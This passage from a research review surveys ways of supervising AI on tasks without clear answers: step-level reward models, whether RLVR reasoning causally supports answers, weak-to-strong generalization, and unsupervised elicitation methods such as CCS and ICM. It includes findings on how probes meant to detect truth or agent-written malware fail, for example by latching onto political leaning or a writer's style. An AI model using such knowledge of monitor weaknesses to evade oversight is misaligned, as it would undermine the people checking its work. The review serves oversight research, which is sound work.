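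OpenAI's labelers also had the answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a common way to avoid human labelers, which is to have a model finish a solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the known answer. Uesato and colleagues recommended process supervision mainly for tasks without a reliable way to score results, but all these ways of labeling steps depend on having one. *LeanPRM* (2026) doesn't need a final answer because it takes step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, but nobody can translate the woman's question into Lean.

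### Relevance and weight

Legal steps can be hard to grade even with an answer key. In one training example from Lee and colleagues, a car has hit a pedestrian who says he was in the crosswalk, and a neighbor is ready to testify that he always crosses outside it. In the solution, the testimony is admissible because it describes a habit and courts admit evidence of habit. The grading model's critique goes back and forth over whether this counts as a habit, since the neighbor has only seen the man "frequently" and some jurisdictions require more regularity, but it ends by marking the step correct. Whether the testimony describes a habit is a matter of degree, which a label of "correct" or "incorrect" can't express.

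Some recent work on law narrows the task to something that can be scored. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) describes a model that predicts criminal sentences and gets an extra reward for identifying relevant factors, such as the sum of money at stake. According to *JPO* (2026), most datasets of court judgments don't label the reasoning between the facts and the verdict. Its method uses a stronger model to write that reasoning in four fixed stages, and later rewards complete structure and consistency between steps. But a complete, consistent argument can still give a factor the wrong weight. *LexReward* (2026) grades legal answers more broadly, using written criteria for several kinds of quality.

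In ethics and policy, an argument can be bad even if every step is true. Suppose a model tells the woman that reporting her brother would probably end their relationship, that his children depend on his income, and that the tax office may catch him anyway, so she should say nothing. Somebody checking the reasons one at a time might find nothing false. The answer may still be wrong because it ignores the people who pay for the fraud, or gives the family too much weight. A list of equally true reasons could support reporting him. People disagree mostly about the last step, from the reasons to the conclusion, so grading the earlier steps doesn't settle the disagreement.

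The usual ways of combining step scores, multiplying them or taking the lowest, also suit proofs better than advice, because one false step makes a proof invalid. Reasons for a decision add up, so four good ones may be enough even if a fifth is poor. Taking the lowest score would rate the whole argument as no better than its worst reason.

*MoReBench* (2025) offers a way to include weight. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote criteria for judging the reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. They weighted each criterion from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). To test the criteria, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, not a significant difference. This is an achievement because the criteria can reward good reasoning without favoring a side. For the same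 reason, the woman couldn't use them to choose between two good arguments.

The scores also depend on how the experts wrote their criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026) found in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that 44% of the experts' lists broke the benchmark's own rule about how general a criterion should be. Rewriting the lists to follow the rule raised models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. They also had models write criteria, and lists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what the experts had included. In a separate comparison on 100 dilemmas, considerations found only in the models' lists outnumbered those found only in the experts' by 2.26 to 1. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are better at moral reasoning than the original scores suggested. That seems right for spotting relevant considerations, but a longer list may still be badly weighted.

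### Whether the reasoning supports the answer

Since steps are so hard to grade, it would be convenient if rewarding right answers also produced reasoning that supports them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether RLVR does this on 40 tasks that a program can check, such as small sudokus and matrix operations. The main results come from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

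Their first measure, causal importance, captures how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after its first *k* tokens (word fragments), made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability *p*_k of the answer it would otherwise have given. With *T* tokens in all,

causal importance = (1/*T*) Σ JS(*p*_k, *p*_T), summed over *k* = 1 to *T*.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means the model's answer was effectively fixed before it wrote any reasoning.

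The second measure, sufficiency, is whether the reasoning is clear enough to follow on its own. The team deleted the answer from the reasoning and asked another model to infer the answer, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

RLVR improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning learned about as well. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. These were small models, and larger ones working on harder problems may depend more on their reasoning. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that models can also get worse at checking reasoning step by step during RLVR, even as they get better at judging final answers.

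Yu and colleagues found two remedies. On eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, training on just 64 examples of a stronger model's reasoning before RLVR raised both measures substantially. Adding either measure to the reward also helped, with little or no loss of accuracy. The added reward is attractive for fuzzy tasks because neither measure requires an answer key or step-by-step grading. But a one-sided case for saying nothing about the brother would also score high on both measures, as long as the model's conclusion depended on its reasons and a reader could infer it from them.

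## Weak supervisors and strong models: from benchmark questions to human preferences

Reward models and step labels both depend on supervisors who can tell good work from bad. Weak-to-strong training instead assumes that the supervisor is worse at the task than the model and will often get the labels wrong. Researchers hope that a capable model learned most of what it needs in pretraining, so that it can infer the task even from flawed labels. It may then answer correctly where the labels were wrong.

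In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI, using a small model to represent humans and a large model to represent an AI system more capable than humans. The experiment has three steps.

1. The team trains the small model, the weak supervisor, on half of a dataset with its true labels.
2. The small model labels the other half, and the large model, the student, trains on those labels, mistakes included.
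3. A second copy of the large model trains on the true labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do with good supervision.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is then

PGR = (student − weak)/(ceiling − weak).

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, then PGR = (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5, or 50%. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling. Some students do worse than their supervisor, which makes PGR negative, and some beat the ceiling, which makes it greater than 1.

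This is much cheaper than sandwiching because it needs no human participants. But the first step, the third step and the test all require true labels, so the design works only where such labels exist. Burns and colleagues also checked results against the true labels many times while improving their methods, though they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language benchmarks out of that process.

### Benchmarks, chess and ChatGPT

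The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them in three settings. The first was 22 language benchmarks on subjects such as science, common sense, sentiment and ethics, converted into two-way choices. In the second, the models had to find the best move in chess puzzles. In the third, they were reward models trained on comparisons that OpenAI had collected for ChatGPT.

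| Setting | PGR with plain weak labels | As the student gets larger | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the models are close in size | Falls | Bootstrapping |
| ChatGPT preferences | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Roughly flat | Extra training on the dialogues |

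Someone who had run only the benchmarks might have expected to recover half the gap on preferences too, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points. Burns and colleagues similarly concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to models more capable than their human supervisors.

Chess puzzles have the clearest answers of the three settings, yet the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing there, so the clarity of a task's answers doesn't by itself explain where the method works. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse on chess than a model of the same size with no puzzle training. The training also differed between settings. Students went through the benchmark data twice with early stopping, but through the chess data five times and the preference data once without it. The ethics benchmarks might have shown whether fuzzier subjects do worse under identical training,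 but the published plots replace the dataset names with numbers for confidentiality.

Later work with open models confirmed the basic effect and found that its size varied widely across crisp tasks. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI saw consistent weak-to-strong gains on 21 language datasets. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) had GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, supervise a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. PGR was 46% on science questions (SciQ), 21% on commonsense reading questions (CosmosQA) and only 4% on yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ). All three datasets have answer keys, and the ceiling was more than 20 points above the weak supervisor on each. A PGR of 10% on preferences may therefore have nothing to do with fuzziness.

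### The remedies

A student that trains on weak labels for too long starts to copy its supervisor's mistakes. In the preference experiments with a wide gap between student and supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data.

The *confidence loss* counters this by mixing the student's own answer into the training target. Let *f*_w be the probability the weak supervisor gives to "yes", and let *f̂* be the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1. The student then trains towards

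(1 − α)*f*_w + α*f̂*.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.9, and α is 0.75. The student's answer rounds to 1, so the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. This target barely moves the student, whereas training on the weak label alone would have pulled it towards "no". Burns and colleagues started α at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training, so that the student could first learn from the weak labels what the task was.

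The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It did slightly worse than plain weak labels when the student was small. Burns and colleagues had balanced the benchmarks' answers, and they used this balance to set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch came out as "yes". They say this is practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

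The confidence loss strengthens a student's own opinions, which helps only if those opinions are mostly right. In Lang and colleagues' experiments, it raised PGR from 46% to 61% on the science questions but lowered PGR from 4% to −11% on the yes/no questions. With a better supervisor, it raised PGR from 18% to 33% on the same yes/no questions. EleutherAI tried several changes to the training, mostly without success, and only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of helping consistently.

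Bootstrapping uses a chain of models between the small model and the student, in which each model labels data for the next, slightly larger one. This improved PGR on chess, where wide gaps between models had been the problem. In preliminary tests, it helped only a little on the benchmarks and not at all on preferences.

For preferences, it helped to train the student on the ChatGPT dialogues before it saw any weak labels. It learned to predict the text of both good and bad responses, without labels showing which ones people had preferred. This raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by 10 to 20 percentage points. PGR reached 30–40% when the researchers also stopped training at the best point, which they found using the true labels. Nobody could do that in practice, because anyone who had the true labels wouldn't need a weak supervisor. More recently, two researchers at Anthropic reached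 a PGR of 23% with small open models after seven days of work, and AI agents then raised it to 97%.

### From one preference dataset to another

In the ChatGPT experiment, the training and test comparisons came from the same data. A working reward model also has to score requests and responses unlike those it learned from. Le, Cao and colleagues (*When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, 2026) tested this with three datasets that compare responses for helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three that compare them for harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They trained a supervisor and a student on one dataset, then tested both on the other two of the same kind with no further training. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion.

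Even preference datasets differ considerably from one another. The preferred response averages 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 but 56 in Anthropic Helpful. In UltraFeedback, the preferences come from GPT-4's ratings.

Le and colleagues measure the *source gain*, the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's on the dataset they both trained on, and the *target gain*, the same difference on a new dataset. They call these the weak-to-strong raw gain and the absolute out-of-distribution gain. Their net transfer score is the target gain minus any amount by which the student scored below its supervisor on the source dataset. For example, a student trained with one method on HelpSteer3 scored 9.95 points above its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful but 15.67 points below it on HelpSteer3, so the method's net score was −5.72.

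Some students' gains over their supervisors shrank or reversed on new datasets. A Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence loss beat its supervisor by 1.23 points on that dataset but scored 0.39 points below it on Anthropic Harmless. Another, trained on Anthropic Harmless with plain weak labels, beat its supervisor by 1.48 points there and by 0.52 on RAIL. Le and colleagues conclude that tests on data from the same source as the training data can overstate a reward model's reliability.

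That is a fair warning about individual cases, but the averages partly point the other way. Averaging the published accuracies over all the datasets and both model families gives these gains, in percentage points:

| Training method | Average source gain | Average target gain | Target gains below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weak labels | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1 of 24 |
| Confidence loss | 0.7 | 2.5 | 5 of 24 |
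| Representation anchoring | 2.3 | 3.4 | 1 of 24 |

With plain weak labels, students gained about twice as much over their supervisors on unfamiliar datasets as on the source dataset, and the only negative gain was −0.04. The gain was probably smaller on the source dataset because the supervisor had already learned it nearly as well as the student could. On unfamiliar datasets, the student's broader pretraining probably helped more. Predicting the gain on unfamiliar datasets from the gain on the source dataset would, on average, have underestimated it.

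The students still lost accuracy on new data, but mostly for reasons other than the weak labels. A large model trained on one dataset's true labels scored an average of 5.22 points lower on a second dataset than a large model trained on the second dataset's true labels. Replacing the first dataset's true labels with weak ones lowered the score by only another 1.15 points. The larger loss occurred because what people or GPT-4 preferred in one dataset imperfectly predicted what they preferred in another.

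The supervisor may also have to label unfamiliar data. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and had them label distorted ones. For 11 of 19 kinds of distortion, the student ended up worse than its supervisor. Unfamiliar data did less harm with preferences. A supervisor trained on helpfulness comparisons labeled harmlessness comparisons, and the student learned from them to write responses, which GPT-4o judged. PGR was 22%, compared with 23% when the supervisor had trained on harmlessness. However, the student of the helpfulness supervisor had three times as much training data, which may have hidden some of the harm.

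### Keeping the student close to its pretraining

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset pushes the student towards features peculiar to that dataset and away from more general ones it learned earlier. Their remedy, *representation anchoring*, keeps a frozen copy of the large model from before the training. As the student reads a response, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. The training loss becomes

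loss = weak-label loss + λ × *D*,

where *D* is the average squared difference between the student's numbers and the frozen copy's in the last layer, taken over the tokens of the response. A larger λ keeps the student closer to the copy. This added about 14% to the training time in one typical run.

Anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. That is less impressive than it looks because the count includes each anchored student's target result twice. The net transfer score equals the target gain when a student loses nothing on the source, and anchored students never lost anything there. The averages in the table above are better evidence, although the paper's tables disagree slightly on a few anchored scores. In a small practical test, Le and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of four responses. The models trained with anchoring picked correctly about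 2 percentage points more often than those trained on plain weak labels.

Anchoring also clearly failed in one case. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 did slightly better than its supervisor on that dataset, but 2.61 points worse on Anthropic Helpful. Changing the anchor's layer or strength didn't fix this. Better labels wouldn't have either, since the large model trained on HelpSteer3's true labels also scored below the weak supervisor on Anthropic Helpful, at 58.4% against 59.4%.

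Drifting representations may not be the main problem. The lightest of the three anchors Le and colleagues tried worked best, so staying as close as possible to pretraining did not work best. Penalizing changes in the model's weights instead of its representations gave a larger gain on one target (9.03 points against 7.93) and a smaller one on another (4.16 against 8.19). In 2023, Burns and colleagues tried several ways of restricting the student's training and found no improvement. The datasets also differ in length, style and labeling rules, and Le and colleagues say they can't separate these causes.

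### When the gap is one comparison wide

PGR works well when the ceiling is far above the weak supervisor, but on preferences the gap is often small. Le and colleagues studied twelve cases, covering two model families on six source datasets. The ceiling was on average only 2.2 points above the weak supervisor, and in three cases it was less than half a point above.

The Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence loss is the extreme example. The weak supervisor scored 87.97%, the ceiling was 88.05% and the student scored 89.20%. This gives

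PGR = (89.20 − 87.97)/(88.05 − 87.97) = 1.23/0.08 = 15.375, or 1537.5%.

The test set has 1,222 comparisons, so the gap of 0.08 points is a single comparison and the student's gain is about fifteen. Le and colleagues trained each model three times, and the ceiling varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.42 points. With the same student gain, PGR would have been 246% if the ceiling had been one standard deviation higher and −362% if it had been one standard deviation lower. The gap on the science questions of Lang and colleagues was 28.7 points, so raising that ceiling by half a point would change PGR only from 46% to 45%.

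The same large Qwen model also exceeded the 88.05% ceiling, scoring 95.3% on PKU-SafeRLHF after training on RAIL's true labels, seven points higher than after training on PKU-SafeRLHF's own. Dividing by the distance to 88.05% is therefore a poor measure of how much of the model's ability the weak labels brought out.

Reporting gains in percentage points, as Le and colleagues also do, avoids the problem. Another option is to add up the gains and the gaps before dividing. Across the twelve cases, the source gains from plain weak labels totalled 14.4 points and the gaps totalled 26.5, giving a pooled PGR of 54%.

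### Why preferences did worse in 2023

That 54% is about as good as the 2023 result on the language benchmarks and far better than the 10% on ChatGPT's preference data, so preferences may not be especially hard for this method. Burns and colleagues listed the poor preference result among their open questions, and it has several possible explanations.

Preference labels are noisy, as the disagreements over Reddit summaries showed. Purely random noise in the test labels makes the PGR estimate less precise but doesn't lower PGR. If a fraction η of two-way labels is flipped at random, a model whose real accuracy is *a* will score η + (1 − 2η)*a*. PGR is a ratio of differences between scores, so the added η disappears in the subtraction and the factor (1 − 2η) cancels in the division. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the scores of 60, 70 and 80 in the first example become 55, 60 and 65, and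 PGR is still 0.5.

Noise in the *training* labels could matter more, since it may hurt the small and large models by different amounts. Systematic errors have a different effect. If labelers tend to favor long answers, a model trained on their choices will learn to do the same, and a student that judged answers on their merits would do worse when scored against their labels.

Small gaps explain the absurd values in the 2026 results, but they make PGR swing both up and down. Small gaps alone wouldn't keep it near 10% across pairs of models, as it was in 2023.

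A third possibility is that the 2023 students lacked the relevant features because pretraining had taught them little about which responses people prefer. Their improvement after training on the dialogues fits this explanation, although some of the responses came from people or stronger models and may have given the students extra help. The better result in 2026 fits it too, because Meta had already trained the Llama chat models on preference data, whereas the 2023 students had only been pretrained. But the size gap was also much smaller in 2026, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

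Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test, reported in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained students from 154 pretraining snapshots of one large model and 317 of another, using weak labels for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Students from the earliest snapshots failed to beat their supervisors. Students from later snapshots succeeded, and their scores eventually levelled off. In one case, the students' success was closely related to how well a linear classifier could predict the preference from the model's representations (R² ≈ 0.90). This close relationship is less striking because each student was itself a linear classifier on top of a frozen model. The early failures are still good evidence that weak labels can't make up for missing pretraining.

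In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove that, in a simple two-layer network, weak labels can lead the student to the feature a task depends on if pretraining has already narrowed the search to a small set of candidates. The proof assumes this narrowing, so it does not show whether real models have such features for preferences.

A student may also outperform its supervisor by less on preferences than on benchmark questions, however good its pretraining. It can do better on a science question because the right answer is in textbooks it has read. To do better on ChatGPT's preference data, it has to predict what OpenAI's labelers chose while following OpenAI's instructions, and pretraining helps with that only so far as those choices resemble what people generally like. If the student disagrees with a weak label on whether the woman should report her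 brother, it may understand the situation better than its supervisor did, or it may have absorbed a different view of family loyalty from its reading. Scoring the student against the labelers' choices can't show which of these explains the disagreement.

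## Eliciting a model's own knowledge: from school mathematics to political claims

Weak-to-strong training starts from a supervisor's labels, including the incorrect ones. Some researchers instead try to do without labels on the difficult questions. Their methods also rely on what the model learned in pretraining, much of which the model doesn't reliably report. For example, it may repeat a common misconception because people often write it, even if its internal representations distinguish the misconception from the truth.

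*Unsupervised elicitation* tries to get a model to report what it knows without using any labels. *Easy-to-hard generalization* uses labels only for questions that people can answer confidently, in the hope that the model will apply what it learns to harder ones. Both would be most useful on tasks that are hard to supervise, but researchers have mostly tested them on questions with known answers.

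### Labels for the easy questions only

In one experiment, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave a model labeled high-school science questions and tested it on college ones. They measured the *supervision gap recovered* (SGR), a counterpart of PGR whose baseline is the model's own score without examples:

SGR = (easy − unsupervised)/(hard − unsupervised).

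The three terms in SGR are the model's accuracy on hard questions after it has seen easy labeled examples, hard labeled examples, or no labeled examples. Across four datasets of science, trivia and mathematics questions, SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. Hase and colleagues suspect that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, regardless of how hard the questions are. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) applied the idea to reward models, training them on the easier levels of the MATH problems and using them to score solutions to problems at the hardest levels.

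Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer. They estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models, divided each of six datasets into ten levels, and trained models on one level at a time. The gains were largest at neighboring levels and shrank as the gap between training and test levels widened. Some models did worse at distant levels than they had without training.

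The two teams partly disagree about what counts as hard. Kordi and colleagues found that the questions that are hard for models are often not the ones that are hard for people. For supervision, human difficulty matters more, since it determines which questions people can label. Kordi and colleagues also started from models already trained to follow instructions, so easy examples may have had less left to elicit.

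Even the hard questions in these experiments had answer keys. The woman's question about her brother differs from them in more than difficulty because it has no known answer, so we can infer little about it from either result.

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for truth in a model's internal representations instead of its written answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps.

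1. Write each question twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record its internal representation of each. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the final word no longer separates the two groups.
3. Set up a *probe*, a simple formula that turns a representation into a probability that the statement is true. The probe takes a weighted sum of the representation's numbers and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Its weights define a direction in the space of representations.
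4. Choose the weights that minimize the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

[*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋)]² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

Here *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true, respectively. The first term penalizes pairs that don't add up to 1. With *p*₊ = 0.9 and *p*₋ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and the method averages 0.9 and 1 − 0.2 to get an 85% chance that the answer is yes. A probe that always gave 0.5 would be perfectly consistent, but the second term would raise its loss to 0.25.

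The CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the researchers took whichever end scored better against the answer key. Across ten datasets with balanced answers, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for prompting the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. The most promising result came from prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. These lowered one model's accuracy when prompted directly from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%.

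A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that this kind of consistency doesn't single out truth. A probe can be optimal while tracking any yes/no property of the question, such as whether it contains the letter z. If the probe gives *p*₊ = 1 and *p*₋ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, both terms of the loss are exactly zero.

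The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so the team also tested whether training finds them. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews. CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods then often sorted the reviews by the added word instead of by whether they were positive. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion. They seemed to find whatever was most prominent in the representations.

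### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed a stronger requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The score of a labeled dataset *D* is

*U*(*D*) = α Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, the other labeled examples) − the number of contradictions,

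where *y*ᵢ is the label on example *x*ᵢ and α sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose the model has to judge whether honesty is more harmless than lying, and whether writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests for it. Answering "true" to both fits a single concept, harmlessness, so each label makes the other easier to predict. Penalizing contradictions rules out trivial solutions such as labeling everything "true", which would also be easy to predict.

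Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step.

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most likely, given the examples already labeled.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the permitted labels for the conflicting pair and keep the combination with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if *U* rises. If *U* changes by a negative amount Δ, keep the change with probability e^(Δ/*T*), where *T* shrinks as the search goes on.

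The search repeats the last three steps and can revisit earlier labels. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels. They tested the method on judging solutions to grade-school math problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot responses (Alpaca).

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
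|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ICM's labels | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |
| Trained on the true labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – |
| Trained on ordinary human labels | – | – | 65.5 |
| Trained on GPT-4o's labels | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| CCS | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 |

Training on ICM's labels came within about a point of training on the true labels on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. On Alpaca it beat training on human labels, but each human training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority vote of four. The Alpaca result therefore shows only that training on ICM's labels led to better agreement with a majority.

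Wen and colleagues also trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet using a reward model that had learned from ICM's labels. On average, it matched a version trained with high-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code, the opposite of what we would expect if the method only worked on measurable tasks. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better for mathematics and code. But another Anthropic reward model did the grading, so the chat comparison depends on the quality of that model's judgement.

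ICM did no better than chance when the team defined good poems as those that mention the sun, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem suggested that rule.

The benchmarks may also have been too easy. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues showed models a few examples with random labels. This recovered 53–93% of the gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many correctly labeled ones. Bootstrapping, in which the model's predictions become the examples in its next prompt, recovered 83–100% when combined with a check for contradictions. With about 30,000 training examples instead of about 2,000, true labels clearly outperformed these simple methods.

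They also found that the contradiction check for TruthfulQA gave away information about the answers. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. The check required London, Rome and Saint Petersburg to share a label because all three are marked wrong, so a model that could rule out London would also get Saint Petersburg right. When the team ran ICM's published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and someone without true labels wouldn't have known when to stop.

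### When politics stands out more than truth

The usual benchmarks for these methods have balanced answers, a definite answer to every question, and no feature that stands out to the model more than truth does. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that each lack one of these simplifying properties.

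They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters that had only been pretrained, and had them answer without written reasoning. The methods included CCS, bootstrapping, and a probe based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the paired representations differ most. For easy-to-hard generalization, they trained a probe on labeled comparisons of two numbers. They didn't run ICM, but bootstrapping produces labels of similar accuracy with much less compute.

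One experiment tested how the methods handle prominent features unrelated to truth by having the 8-billion-parameter model choose between a right and a wrong solution to each GSM8K problem. When the prompt attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to a randomly chosen solution left most methods within 5 points of their original accuracy, and changing its tense left most within 2.

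The LIAR dataset is closer to real use. It contains statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with separate, uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers agreed more with the political labels than with the factual ones, as they should. But for every method except ensembles of PCA probes, this was also true when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct.

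Missing knowledge may explain part of this. A small model lacks many of the facts behind politicians' claims, while the politicians' leaning often shows in the wording. But the same thing happened with Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, even though judging whether a comment is sexually explicit requires no outside facts. On that question, every method except bootstrapping produced answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

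### When nearly all the examples are safe

CCS was designed for balanced data, but someone who wants a model to spot malicious code will have mostly harmless code to train on. On GSM8K, the CCS and PCA probes became significantly worse when trained only on correct solutions, but did as well or better when trained only on incorrect ones. The second result is surprising. When all the solutions are incorrect, every "Yes" version is false and every "No" version is true, so subtracting each version's average should remove the information about truth along with the effect of the words "Yes" and "No".

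Canavan and colleagues then tested probes on Ctrl-Z, a set of ten-command sequences written by AI agents. Some of the sequences download and run dummy malware. The researchers measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen safe sequence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons exceeded 0.75, and only with the larger model, where it reached 0.87. With the smaller model, it reached 0.67.

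That 0.87 shows remarkable transfer from comparing numbers to detecting malware, but it may overstate how well the probe transfers. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so the probe could have gained some of its accuracy by picking up the weaker model's style.

### Questions with no factual answer

An ideal method would also show when a question has no factual answer. To test this, the team mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. Correct solutions should get very high truth scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and political claims something in between. The measure is

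relative confidence = ½Var(*G*) / [½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

where *G* and *P* are the scores on GSM8K and on the political claims, Var is their variance and μ their average. It equals 50% if the two sets of scores are distributed alike, and approaches 100% if the political scores cluster tightly around the average GSM8K score.

No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on GSM8K. If the averages are equal, 60% means that the standard deviation of the scores is only about 1.2 times as large on arithmetic as on politics.

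Relative confidence can be low for more than one reason. If the variance is 4 on GSM8K and 1 on politics, and the averages are equal, relative confidence is 80%. Moving the averages four points apart lowers it to 31%, even though the political scores are no more spread out. This is roughly what happened with CCS, which mainly separated mathematics from politics. Bootstrapping failed in a more troubling way. It ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct, according to the team's own summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026).

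Even if political claims have right answers, as some philosophers would say, we shouldn't trust a method that reaches its answers by sorting claims according to political side.

ICM has done better on moral judgements. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) found that ICM's labels agreed with crowdsourced ones at least 81% of the time on Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements. On the ETHICS benchmark, ICM raised the smaller Llama model's accuracy from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on judging which of two situations is more pleasant.

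This is evidence that elicitation can work on moral questions, but mostly on those where people agree. ETHICS excludes ambiguous items and keeps clearer ones, such as one about feeding a neighbor's dog expired meat. There may be no widely shared view to recover on what the woman should decide about her brother.

### Two proposed remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried *ensembling*, which combines many probes in the hope that at least one tracks truth. They used up to 256 random or PCA directions and weighted each by whether it agreed with the rest or by how well it did on the easy labeled task. They also trained a single probe on both the CCS loss and the easy labels, so that the labels might rule out irrelevant features.

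Both remedies sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. The PCA ensembles avoided following political leaning on LIAR but still followed toxicity on Civil Comments. If most probes track politics, weighting them by agreement reinforces that bias.

Adding labels for easy questions helps only if the model represents truth similarly on easy and hard questions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that probes transferred less well when checking a statement took more steps. In a model's early layers, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

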